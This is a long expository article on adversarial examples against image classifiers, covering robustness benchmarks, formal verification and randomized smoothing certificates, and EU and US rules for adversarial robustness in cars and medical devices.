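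Supporters of the excluded defences can fairly say that exclusion doesn't prove a defence ineffective. Croce and colleagues accept that randomness can improve robustness and that some guarantees depend on it. RobustBench's published summary of its rules also exempts defences with provable guarantees from its general criticism. The dispute is about the remaining defences, where the evidence of robustness is that attacks on them failed.

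Part of the disagreement is over what to measure. A randomised network may classify the same altered picture correctly on one run and wrongly on the next. If it errs 20% of the time, an evaluator who runs it once will probably record a success for the defence, but an attacker who can submit the picture ten times will get at least one wrong answer with a probability of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. An attacker gets these repeated chances against a car that films a sign in many frames, but not against an insurer that reads each claim once. The robust accuracy of a randomised defence therefore means little without the number of attempts.

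The other difficulty is the amount of computation required. Suppose purifying a picture takes 100 passes through a network. An attacker who averages the gradient over 20 random runs at each of 100 steps then needs 200,000 passes for a single picture. Evaluators are tempted to use fewer runs or steps, which makes the defence look better. Tramèr's group showed in 2020 that averaging may not be enough anyway.

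Wang suggests that obscured gradients may still hinder attackers in practice, even though a rigorous test has to assume that attackers can get round them. This is true of an attacker in a hurry, but somebody altering one scan for a large insurance payment can run the 200,000 passes, and can first try attacking a surrogate without the defence. Until there is an agreed test for these methods, a high AutoAttack score for one of them is best read as a failure of AutoAttack, a possibility that was foreseeable from the rules.

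### Agents that write the attacks

Adaptive attacks are the better test, but each defence takes an expert days or weeks to attack, which is why the leaderboard relies on a fixed package. Language-model agents that write and run code could reduce that time. *AutoAdvExBench*, presented at the ICML conference in 2025, gave such agents the papers and code of published defences and asked them to produce adversarial examples. In the headline results, agents broke 13% and 21% of the real defences. They did much better on simplified versions written as teaching exercises. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in untidy research code rather than in the idea behind the attack.

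Developers have since replaced the models behind those agents, so these results are a poor guide to what current agents could do. If agents become reliable at this, RobustBench could run an adaptive attack on every submission, including the randomised and purifying defences it now excludes. The MeanSparse entries would have been an easy case, since the attack that corrected their scores was published in 2018.

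## Proving that no small change alters the answer

Even a very good attacking agent could only show that a network is fragile, not that it is robust. A certificate settles the matter for one picture. Given a network f, a picture x and a budget ε, it is a proof that

f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The proof covers every change within the allowed limit, including those that future attacks might find. But it holds only for the picture, the exact weights and the kind of change it was computed for. A carmaker that retrains its network, or rounds the weights to fit a cheaper chip, has to redo the proof.

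A certificate shows only that the answer stays the same, not that it is right. A network that calls every X-ray healthy could be certified on every X-ray at any budget. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that a network classifies correctly and for which the proof succeeds. This share is a lower bound on robust accuracy.

A deployed system has access only to the picture it receives, which an attacker may already have altered, and not to the original. The certificate still helps because distance is the same in both directions. If no change of size ε or less alters the answer for the received picture, and the attacker changed the original by at most ε, then the original would have had the same answer.

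### Exact proofs and the number of cases

Much of this research deals with networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive values unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Each unit is linear on either side of zero. Once the side is fixed for every unit, the search for a harmful change becomes a set of linear inequalities, which a standard algorithm called the simplex method solves quickly. But a network with n units has 2ⁿ combinations of sides, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

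*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) avoids splitting most ReLU units into two cases. It runs the simplex method while letting some units temporarily break the ReLU rule, then repairs those units one by one. It splits a unit only after repairing it five times. Splitting about a tenth of the units often narrowed the remaining values enough that only one case was possible for each of the others.

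"Reluplex: An Efficient SMT Solver for Verifying Deep Neural Networks" reports tests of the solver on 45 networks from a prototype system that tells unmanned aircraft when to turn to avoid a collision. Each network has five inputs and 300 units, while earlier dedicated tools had handled networks with 10 to 20 units. One property concerned the score for "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The solver proved this property for 41 of the networks in about 110 hours total and ran out of time on the other four.

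Proof time also rose steeply with the perturbation budget. For one input, a robustness proof took 6 seconds at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.01 and 4 hours at 0.1. For another, the program found an adversarial example at 0.05 and proved that none exists at 0.025, which an attack cannot do.

Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete, by showing how to turn any problem from a class of hard logic problems into a network. Real networks can be far easier to verify than the worst case, though, and later programs exploit this by calculating bounds before they split the problem into cases.

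### Bounds for a network of two units

Interval bound propagation is faster than exact verification but less precise. It replaces each input value with a range and calculates the resulting range for every unit, layer by layer. If the lowest score in the correct class's range is higher than the highest score in every other class's range, no change within the input ranges can alter the answer.

Take a network with two inputs and two ReLUs:

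h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

s = 2.5 − h₁ − h₂

The network classifies the picture as a STOP sign when the score s is positive. The original picture has x₁ = x₂ = 0, which gives s = 2.5. The attacker may change each input by up to 1, so x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ both lie between −2 and 2, and h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 2. The lowest score these ranges allow is 2.5 − 2 − 2 = −1.5. Because this is negative, the proof fails.

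The network is in fact safe. For h₁ to reach 2, both inputs must be 1, and then h₂ is 0. The intervals lose the information that both units depend on the same inputs.

Linear bounds keep some of it. For z between −2 and 2, max(0, z) never rises above the straight line z/2 + 1. Using this line for both units gives

h₁ + h₂ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3

Because x₂ cancels, the lowest possible score rises to −0.5. That is better, but still not a proof.

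Splitting into cases completes the proof. If x₁ + x₂ is negative, h₁ is 0 and h₂ is at most 2, so the score is at least 0.5. If x₁ + x₂ is positive, the second unit must be split too. When x₁ − x₂ is also positive, h₁ + h₂ equals 2x₁, which is at most 2. When x₁ − x₂ is negative, h₂ is 0 and h₁ is at most 2. The score is therefore at least 0.5 in all three cases, so the picture has a certificate. The inputs to the two units have four combinations of signs, but the proof needed only three cases because the bound on h₂ covered both combinations in which x₁ + x₂ is negative. In a large network, whether the proof finishes depends on reducing the number of cases in this way.

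### The verification competition of 2026

The leading program, α,β-CROWN, works much like this example. It carries linear bounds through the whole network, adjusts the slopes of the lines to tighten the bounds, and splits units into cases, processing many cases at once on a graphics chip. It won the latest annual competition, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Thirteen programs entered, and the regular track had 24 benchmarks. For the year before, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) counted 8 teams and 16 benchmarks in the regular track in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

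A task consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a program solves it by proving the property or finding a counterexample. The networks ranged from a few hundred parameters to 138 million. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 regular tasks (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. Almost a third of the tasks concern very small text classifiers with 30 inputs, and α,β-CROWN solved 91% of the rest. The table gives its results on some of those remaining tasks.

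| Benchmark | Input values | Tasks | Proved | Counterexample | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| YOLO object detector | 8,112 | 72 | 66 | 0 | 6 |
| German traffic signs | 2,700 to 12,288 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

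For the aircraft networks from 2017, proofs that once took hours or days now finish within a limit of 116 seconds. The worst result is for traffic signs, which is also the most relevant to driving. No program proved any of the three traffic-sign networks robust on any picture, even at a budget of 1/255. These networks restrict most or all of their weights to +1 or −1 so that they can run on cheap hardware, and the best of them is 96% accurate on unaltered German signs.

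The teams that propose the benchmarks select the tasks, so none of these shares is a certified accuracy. The α,β-CROWN team itself proposed the CIFAR-100 and transformer benchmarks, and removed pictures that a basic method could already certify. For the transformers, it also removed pictures for which an attack could change the network's answer.

The runner-up, Vibecheck, solved 3,108 tasks. Its developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding agent, so such agents can help build verifiers as well as attacks.

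### When a proof is wrong

A certificate's reliability depends on the program that produced it. In the regular track, α,β-CROWN gave one wrong answer, on a benchmark designed to hide counterexamples from ordinary attacks, while NeuralSAT, which finished fourth, gave 94. The program ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer tasks, 77 more than the winner, but these proofs need an independent check. ACT gave ten wrong answers elsewhere, and the transformer benchmark can hardly expose a false proof because its designers had removed the pictures with known adversarial examples.

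Rounding causes a subtler problem. Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round every result. On a set of 50 tasks about adaptive cruise control, α,β-CROWN reported 34 proofs, and two other programs each reported 17 counterexamples. Since 34 and 17 add up to 51, the results conflict on at least one task. The rules allow this in borderline cases, because a counterexample that misses the condition by up to 0.0001 earns full points but does not overrule a proof. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

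### Certifying a vote among noisy copies

Case-splitting still struggles with large networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, avoid analysing the network at all. They turn any classifier f into a new one, g, which adds random Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of a picture, runs f on each copy and returns the most common answer. If f gives the top class with probability p_A and the runner-up with probability p_B, no change with an ℓ2 length below

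R = (σ/2) × [Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)]

can alter g's answer. In practice they set p_B to 1 − p_A, which simplifies the radius to σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A).

The proof uses the worst classifier that still has the measured p_A. Its boundary is flat and at right angles to the attacker's change, and all its errors lie on the side towards which the picture moves. The boundary is σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A) from the original picture. Once the attacker has moved the picture that far, half the noisy copies fall on the wrong side and the vote is tied. Cohen and colleagues also prove that nobody can certify a larger radius from these probabilities alone.

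With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p_A) is 2.33 and the radius is about 1.16. This covers a change of one colour value over its full range, or of 100 values by 25/255 each. But a change of 4/255 to all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour picture has an ℓ2 size of √150,528 × 4/255, or about 6.1, more than five times the radius. Spread evenly over the picture, a change of ℓ2 size 1.16 moves each value by only 0.76/255, less than one step in an ordinary image file.

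More noise gives a larger radius only if f still classifies the noisy picture correctly. The number of samples also limits the radius. Even if all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same answer, the largest radius that the standard calculation can certify with 99.9% confidence is about 3.8σ. Reaching a radius of 6.1 would require a σ of 1.6, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

### What the sampling costs

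Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a neural network, so the method estimates a cautious lower limit from samples. If 99% of the copies get the same answer, the certified radius at σ = 0.5 is about 1.15 with 100,000 copies, which is close to the ideal, but only about 0.67 with 100 copies. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet picture on the hardware of the time. That would be fast enough for analyzing a scan in a radiology department but too slow for driving.

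Giving an answer without a certificate is much faster. With 100 copies it took 0.15 seconds, in which a car at 60 km/h travels 2.5 metres. However, the classifier abstained on 12% of pictures because the vote was too close, compared with 1% with 10,000 copies. An attacker can choose a change just inside the certified radius that leaves the vote nearly tied, so that the classifier gives no answer. On a motorway, this could be as disruptive as a wrong answer.

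Bad luck in the sampling can also produce a radius that is too large, with a probability of at most 0.1% in these experiments. A screening programme that issued 100,000 certificates a year could issue up to 100 false ones on average. This is a smaller drawback than the computation required, because the permitted error rate can be lowered with little change in certified accuracy.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation of how noise passes through a linear approximation of the network. It certifies nearly ten times faster than standard smoothing, with higher certified accuracy. Its comparisons also show how much certification depends on training with noise. An earlier method certified 69.8% of CIFAR-10 images when the network had trained on noisy images, but 10.2%, about the same as guessing, when it had not.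 Both figures are for an ℓ1 radius of 0.5, which means that the sizes of all the changes to an image add up to at most 0.5.

### Networks that cannot magnify a change

Another way to certify a picture is to keep the network's Lipschitz constant small, which limits how much a change in the input can change the output. If a two-class network answers by the sign of a score and its Lipschitz constant is at most K, no change smaller than the absolute value of the score divided by K can alter the answer. This limit is the certified radius. With a score of 0.8 and a K of 1, the radius is 0.8. If K were 790,000, the value calculated for AlexNet's layers, the radius would be about a millionth.

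*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) keeps the Lipschitz constant K at 1 by building the network from operations that never increase the distance between two inputs, such as rotations of the internal values and shifts of the image. Computing the certificate then takes one pass through the network and involves no randomness. Earlier networks of this kind stopped improving as they grew, but LipNeXt kept improving up to two billion parameters.

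### Certified and measured accuracy

The table compares certified accuracies with RobustBench scores under attack. The last column covers different networks, which were trained to resist attacks without regard to proofs.

| Data and budget | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy of that network | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 35.5% | 57.2% | 73.7% (best network) |
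| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 108/255 (0.42) | 55.8% | 92.7% | 76.4% at 0.5 (average of 20) |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 1.0, smoothing, 2019 | 37% | 57% | no matching score |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 1.0, LipNeXt, 2026 | 22.4% | 41.0% | no matching score |

The gap in the first row mostly reflects a weak network rather than a weak proof. The 35.5% comes from a competition benchmark of networks trained to be easy to certify, on which α,β-CROWN had 1,000 seconds per picture. It ran out of time on only 1.3% of them, so a perfect verifier could raise the figure to 36.8% at most. Training for tight bounds greatly reduces ordinary accuracy, and better verifiers cannot recover that loss.

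Verifiers matter more at smaller perturbation budgets. The same benchmark tests a wider network at 2/255. Its certified accuracy is 60.3%, with another 14.3% of images undecided, so its true robust accuracy could be as high as 74.6%.

On ImageNet, the smoothed classifier of 2019 still has higher certified accuracy than the two-billion-parameter network at a radius of 1.0, although its ResNet-50 has about an eightieth as many parameters. It needs 100,000 passes per certificate and has a small chance of error, and Cohen and colleagues measured it on only 500 pictures. Neither result would satisfy a hospital or a carmaker, because even the better method fails to certify a correct answer for 63% of pictures at that radius.

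### Patches

An ℓ2 certificate doesn't protect against most stickers because the changes they make are too large. For example, a patch of 30 by 30 pixels that turns black to white has an ℓ2 size of about 52. Patch certificates allow changes of any size but restrict where they can be. (De)randomised smoothing, a patch certificate cited in *Accelerated Smoothing* (2024), derives its guarantee from counting.

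Suppose a program cuts a picture 224 columns wide into 224 overlapping vertical bands, each 20 columns wide, with the last ones wrapping round to the left edge. It classifies each band separately and takes the most common answer. A patch 30 columns wide touches at most 30 + 20 − 1 = 49 bands. At worst, it changes all 49 from the leading class to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by 2 × 49 = 98. The answer is therefore safe if the lead exceeds 98. If 170 bands are classified as a STOP sign and 54 as a speed limit, the lead is 116, so no patch of that width can change the result, wherever it is and whatever is printed on it.

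The program has to recognise a sign from narrow strips, which is likely to reduce its accuracy on unaltered pictures. It also needs the patch's width in advance. The stickers that Ji and colleagues placed along the edge of a sign would touch almost every strip of a close-up picture, so this certificate would not cover them.

### Detectors, controllers and scans

Certificates for complete driving tasks are at an early stage. The YOLO detector in the competition takes images of only 52 by 52 pixels, and its designers replaced the main part of the original network with a much smaller one. A proof for this detector shows that at least one box still identifies the object with enough confidence. It does not rule out boxes around objects that aren't there, which appearing attacks are designed to produce.

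For control, the aim is to prove properties of the vehicle's motion. The verification tool CORA can analyse a network together with the system it steers, for example to check that a car keeps a safe distance over time. Such a proof is much closer to addressing a system-level effect than a proof that a label stays fixed. It still depends on how accurately the equations describe the car, and it starts from measured distances and speeds that an attack on perception could falsify.

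Hu and colleagues also cite certificates from 2025 for systems that fuse several sensors, and from 2023 for medical image segmentation. NNV, one of the competition's programs, handles large networks with conformal prediction, a statistical method that NNV's developers have applied to segmentation. The method scales better than exact analysis, but its guarantees are only probabilistic. None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe uses medical images.

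### Whether attackers stay inside the ball

All the changes within a budget form a region around the picture called a norm ball. Critics of certificates often object that real attackers have no reason to stay inside it, and for driving they are largely right. Stickers, shadows and posters change some pixels by large amounts, and a certified radius of 1.16 gives no guarantee against them.

Researchers have responded by certifying other kinds of change. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) lists versions of smoothing for rotation, translation and more general changes of appearance. The competition includes a benchmark on camera movement, in which α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 tasks and found counterexamples for six. But the movements, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 of a degree, are far smaller than the shaking of a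 camera on a moving car.

Another approach puts an image generator in front of the network and certifies the network over a range of the generator's settings. In one benchmark, five numbers control a picture of the road with a vehicle ahead, and the task is to prove that a network estimates the distance to that vehicle correctly. α,β-CROWN completed the proof in 8 of the 21 cases and found counterexamples in 12. Five numbers are far easier to cover than thousands of pixels, and they can describe changes that no norm ball contains. However, the proof applies only to pictures the generator can produce, and a real road may look different.

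The ball fits medical fraud better, because a dishonest clinic edits the file itself and wants the change to be invisible. Ma, Niu and colleagues' attack on chest X-rays needed to change each pixel value by at most 0.3/255. On a 224 by 224 colour picture, that is an ℓ2 size of at most 0.46, well inside the radius of 1.16. A top-class probability of 0.999 would raise the radius to 1.55, just enough to cover a change of 1/255 per value.

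Two difficulties remain even there. First, the classifier has to recognise disease through noise with a standard deviation of half the brightness range, which may hide a borderline mole more easily than a panda. Second, a change to a medical image can exceed the certified radius and still be invisible. In the blinded test of tissue images by Ghaffari Laleh's group, observers could not reliably see the changes until the budget reached 0.13. If that figure is on the scale from 0 to 1, it allows an ℓ2 size of up to 50 on a picture of 224 by 224 pixels.

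## What laws and safety standards require

Regulators approve whole cars and medical devices, whereas attack scores and certificates describe a network. They consider a product robust enough if the risk remaining after all its safeguards is acceptable for a stated use. The manufacturer argues that the risk is acceptable, and another body usually has to agree. In Europe, that body is a national approval authority for cars and an independent assessor, called a notified body, for all but the lowest-risk medical devices. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices, while carmakers certify their own vehicles and the road-safety regulator can order a recall if it later finds a defect.

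### Safety cases

A safety case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system's remaining risk is acceptable in a particular setting. For a network that reads chest X-rays, the part about adversarial examples might consist of four claims:

1. Outsiders can hardly ever alter an image between the scanner and the network. The evidence is a report from testers who tried.
2. The network withstands most of the alterations that get through. The evidence is its accuracy under adaptive attacks within a stated budget.
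3. Radiologists notice most of the remaining errors. The evidence is a study in which they read attacked images alongside the network's answers.
4. The hospital would detect a series of attacks and stop it. The evidence is its logs and a rehearsal.

Robust accuracy supports only the second claim. A fragile network may still be acceptable if the other three claims are strong. Writing the argument down also exposes its assumptions. For example, the first claim is weak if the attacker works at the hospital.

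Safety cases have an obvious weakness, because the people who write them usually want the product approved. In 2009 Charles Haddon-Cave reviewed the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft, in which 14 people died, and found that the people who prepared its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway.

### Why an average failure rate does not cover attacks

Engineers often state acceptable risk as a rate. The EU's 2022 rules for approving fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, give 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation as an indicative figure. A fleet of 10,000 cars, each driving 3,000 hours a year, would meet that figure with three deaths a year.

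Suppose somebody puts an altered sign at a junction that 200 of these cars pass each day. If the sign fools 60% of them, and one fooled car in 1,000 kills someone, the result is

200 × 0.6 × 0.001 = 0.12 deaths a day, or about 44 a year

The network has not changed and drives just as well everywhere else. These numbers are invented, and a real operator would step in long before the year ended. But an average weights each situation by how often it normally occurs, and an attacker can make the worst situation occur far more often.

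More test driving does not solve this. After 30 million hours without a death, a statistician could say with 95% confidence that the death rate is below 10⁻⁷ per hour, provided that future hours resemble the past ones. If nobody attacked the cars in that time, the test provides no evidence about how safe they are under attack.

Robust accuracy has the opposite limitation, because it assumes that someone attacks every picture. The probability that an attack injures a given patient is a product of four factors:

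P(attack) × P(network fooled) × P(nobody notices) × P(injury)

Each factor is the probability of an event given that the previous one has happened. A robust accuracy of 70% suggests that the second factor is about 0.3, but it doesn't measure the others. If an outsider alters one scan in 10,000 at random, doctors miss a fifth of the resulting errors, and half of the missed errors cause injury, the probability of injury per scan is 0.0001 × 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5, or three in a million.

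A dishonest clinic with a copy of the network can choose the patients, submit only images it knows will fool the network, and pick borderline cases in which doctors miss perhaps 80% of the errors. For those patients, the probability is 1 × 1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, more than 100,000 times as high as in the previous case, although the network's robust accuracy is the same. For a car, the first factor would be the number of altered signs per mile, which cannot be measured from test photographs.

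The FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) states that manufacturers cannot calculate the likelihood of an attack from past incidents or models, so it recommends assessing how easily someone could exploit each weakness. Before a device goes on sale, the manufacturer can assume the worst case or justify a milder assumption.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Of the laws discussed here, only the EU's AI Act mentions adversarial examples by name. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, high-risk AI systems must achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Their security must include, "where appropriate", measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to cause the model to make mistakes. These duties fall mainly on the provider, the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name.

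Article 15 of the EU AI Act doesn't specify a perturbation budget, a required attack or a minimum score. Providers must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use, and Article 13 also requires them to state the levels of robustness and cybersecurity for which they tested it, but they choose the tests. Fraunhofer FOKUS's *Article 15*, a compliance guide, includes a yes-or-no check on whether robustness test reports have been completed and recorded, and a provider could truthfully answer yes even if the results were poor.

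Article 15 of the EU AI Act uses "robustness" for resilience to errors and faults and puts adversarial examples under cybersecurity, whereas researchers use the word for both. Nolte and colleagues try to connect the two vocabularies in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* and find shortcomings in the provisions. The cybersecurity paragraph first requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", but a clinic that perturbs its own patients' images may well be an authorised user. The later sentence on adversarial examples has no such limit, so the duty probably covers attacks by the clinic too, though a provider could dispute this.

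These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for products covered by the laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. They were postponed partly because the technical standards for compliance were late.

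Many devices will be exempt from Article 15 even after August 2028. If a manufacturer has sold at least one unit of a model before that date, it may keep selling that model without complying until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Retraining a network to resist attacks might count as a significant change, which would give a manufacturer a reason to leave a fragile network unchanged.

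The duties on medical devices may also shrink. By August 2027 the European Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equal protection, and Article 15 may then apply only in part. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would simplify medical-device law and amend the list in Annex I.

Article 15 does not apply directly to cars, because vehicle-approval law is listed in Section B of Annex I, and the Act leaves most requirements for products in that section to their own laws. The European Union says those laws will incorporate corresponding requirements "in due course".

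### American rules for medical devices

Since 2023, section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has applied to makers of "cyber devices", broadly devices whose software can connect to the internet. It requires them to have a plan for handling vulnerabilities, maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and list the device's software components. The current FDA guidance, dated 3 February 2026, recommends how to document these measures but is not binding.

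The guidance covers cybersecurity in general, but parts of it fit adversarial examples well. One assumption it gives as a sound example is that an adversary controls the hospital network and can alter data on it, so manufacturers should not assume that scans arrive unchanged. Manufacturers should also analyse attacks that could harm many patients at once, which matters for neural networks because identical copies share the same weaknesses. Test reports should state how independent the testers were from the developers.

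The FDA's AI-specific guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), is still a draft. It is dated January 2025 and marked "Not for implementation". Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that completing it is among the agency's top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026.

The FDA's draft lists "model evasion", another name for attacks with adversarial examples, among the threats to AI devices. To counter it, the FDA suggests adversarial training and strict checks that inputs match expected patterns. Manufacturers who use adversarial training should explain how they managed any loss of accuracy. The sections on validation and cybersecurity set no minimum accuracy under attack.

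The draft recommends two kinds of security test as a minimum: fuzz testing, which feeds a program malformed inputs, and penetration testing, in which experts try to break in. Fuzz testing is unlikely to find adversarial examples, because they are well-formed images and random changes of the same size rarely fool a network. A penetration test could find them, but only if the testers attack the network as well as the software around it. A manufacturer could therefore run both tests without trying a gradient-based attack on the network. Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions* points to more specific guidance in AAMI CR515:2025, which covers threat modelling for medical devices that use machine learning.

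The FDA has so far published only a discussion paper on devices based on generative AI, and the paper creates no requirements. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes the FDA's proposal to base its expectations for a device on the device's clinical significance and autonomy. A model that drafts notes for a doctor would face lower expectations than one that prescribes by itself. Comments closed on 19 October 2026.

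### UN vehicle regulations and technical standards

UN Regulation 155, on vehicle cybersecurity, has applied to all new cars in the EU since July 2024. Manufacturers must have a certified system for managing cyber risks, assess the risks to each type of vehicle, and test their protective measures. They must also report to the approval authority at least once a year. The regulation doesn't specify any attack that a perception network must be tested against or any score it must reach.

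UN Regulation 157, which covers systems that keep a car in its motorway lane, shows what a fixed test can look like. If a slower vehicle cuts in after moving sideways in plain view, the car must avoid a collision whenever the time to collision is longer than

v / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v is the difference in speed. The first term is the time needed when braking at 6 m/s², and the second allows for a short delay. For a difference of 36 km/h, or 10 m/s, the limit is about 1.2 seconds. Testers can reproduce this on a track, and the result means the same for every manufacturer. The regulation has no similar formula for altered signs or false lidar points. A broader UN regulation on automated driving, which negotiators planned to put to a vote in June 2026, relies heavily on safety cases and audits.

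Several technical documents help manufacturers build their arguments. All are voluntary, although an approval authority may accept them as evidence of good practice.

| Document | Subject | Test or threshold for attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Hazards from systems that work as designed but not well enough, such as a camera blinded by low sun | Neither; leaves cyberattacks to other standards |
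| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Safety of AI in road vehicles, including a safety argument | No common threshold; manufacturers set their own targets |
| ISO/IEC 24029, parts 1 (2021) and 2 (2023) | Assessing the robustness of neural networks; part 2 covers formal proofs | Methods, but no pass mark |
| NIST AI 100-2 (2025) | Names and categories of attacks and defences | Neither |

ISO 21448 and Regulation 155 may both fail to cover an adversarial sticker on a road sign. A manufacturer could leave the sticker out of an ISO 21448 analysis because it is a deliberate attack. The manufacturer could also leave it out of a Regulation 155 analysis, because that regulation defines cybersecurity as protecting vehicles from threats to their electrical or electronic components, and the sticker doesn't tamper with any of them. A careful manufacturer would still include stickers in one of the two analyses.

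### Flexible duties or fixed tests

The 2017 survey left open whether one evaluation method could serve every application, and lawmakers have not settled the question. Article 15 obliges the Commission only to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The European and American documents share a procedure of considering who might attack, assessing the possible damage, testing the protections and monitoring the product after it goes on sale. This procedure works for both cars and scanners, but a robust accuracy score is not enough to compare them because the same score can go with very different risks, as the two hospital examples showed.

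One good argument for flexible duties is that an app that chooses among acne creams needs less protection than a network that decides who has surgery. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* offers criteria for adjusting safeguards, including robustness and human oversight, to the risk. Another argument is that fixed tests become outdated, and amending a regulation may take years. RobustBench can correct a score as soon as someone reports a better attack, as it did for the MeanSparse networks.

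One argument for fixed tests is that people often evaluate their own work poorly. In 2020, for example, Tramèr's group circumvented thirteen defences whose inventors had evaluated them. A manufacturer with a product to sell has even less reason to attack it hard, and a weak test is difficult to challenge when the law uses a word like "appropriate". Vague duties also burden honest companies. The European Union acknowledged that late standards had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

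A reasonable compromise would be a fixed minimum test for each type of product, followed by an adaptive attack from independent experts. The manufacturer would have to publish the budget, the number of attempts and what the experts knew about the neural network. Failing the minimum test would be enough to reject a product, but a better attack might still succeed against one that passed. The FDA's advice on penetration testing already covers independence, scope and methods, so regulators would mainly need to add the neural network to the list of targets.

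### Safeguards for a network that stays fragile

If a manufacturer cannot make the network robust, the rules favour adding safeguards to the rest of the system. Article 15 of the EU AI Act allows providers to achieve robustness through redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans. A backup adds little if the same attack can fool it, so a safety case should include tests of attacks on the network and its backup together.

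Access control keeps attackers away from the file. The FDA draft suggests using cryptographic hashes to guard against poisoned training data, the same check that Finlayson and colleagues proposed for scans. It also suggests checking inputs against expected patterns, but this is weaker because an image perturbed by a few brightness steps passes most such checks.

For devices that assist doctors, the draft emphasizes how well doctor and device perform together. Manufacturers usually measure this in a reader study, which compares doctors' results with and without the device. If the study uses only ordinary images, it can't show whether doctors would catch an error caused by an attack. Adding some attacked images would test this with little extra effort. Driverless cars lack the safeguard of human review, since nobody checks a braking decision before the car acts on it.

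Monitoring has to track errors by location, because an attack may barely change the overall error rate. Suppose the fleet in the earlier example passes a million signs a day and normally misreads 1% of them. The altered sign adds about 120 errors to the usual 10,000, which nobody would notice in the daily total. But errors at that junction rise from about two a day to 120. The FDA draft recommends watching for shifts in patients, input data and users' behaviour, but a clinic that alters a few dozen scans would barely change the overall averages. An insurer would do better to compare results clinic by clinic.

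If the operator responds to such a warning by keeping its cars away from the junction after two days, the expected toll over a year is 0.24 deaths instead of 44. A lasting repair requires a new version of the network, which the approval process can delay for medical devices. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) offers a partial solution. Knobbe Martens explain that in such a plan the manufacturer describes in advance what it will modify and how it will assess the changes. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes, which could include retraining against newly discovered attacks, without a new application. It would still have to repeat the attacks and proofs in its safety case for each retrained version.
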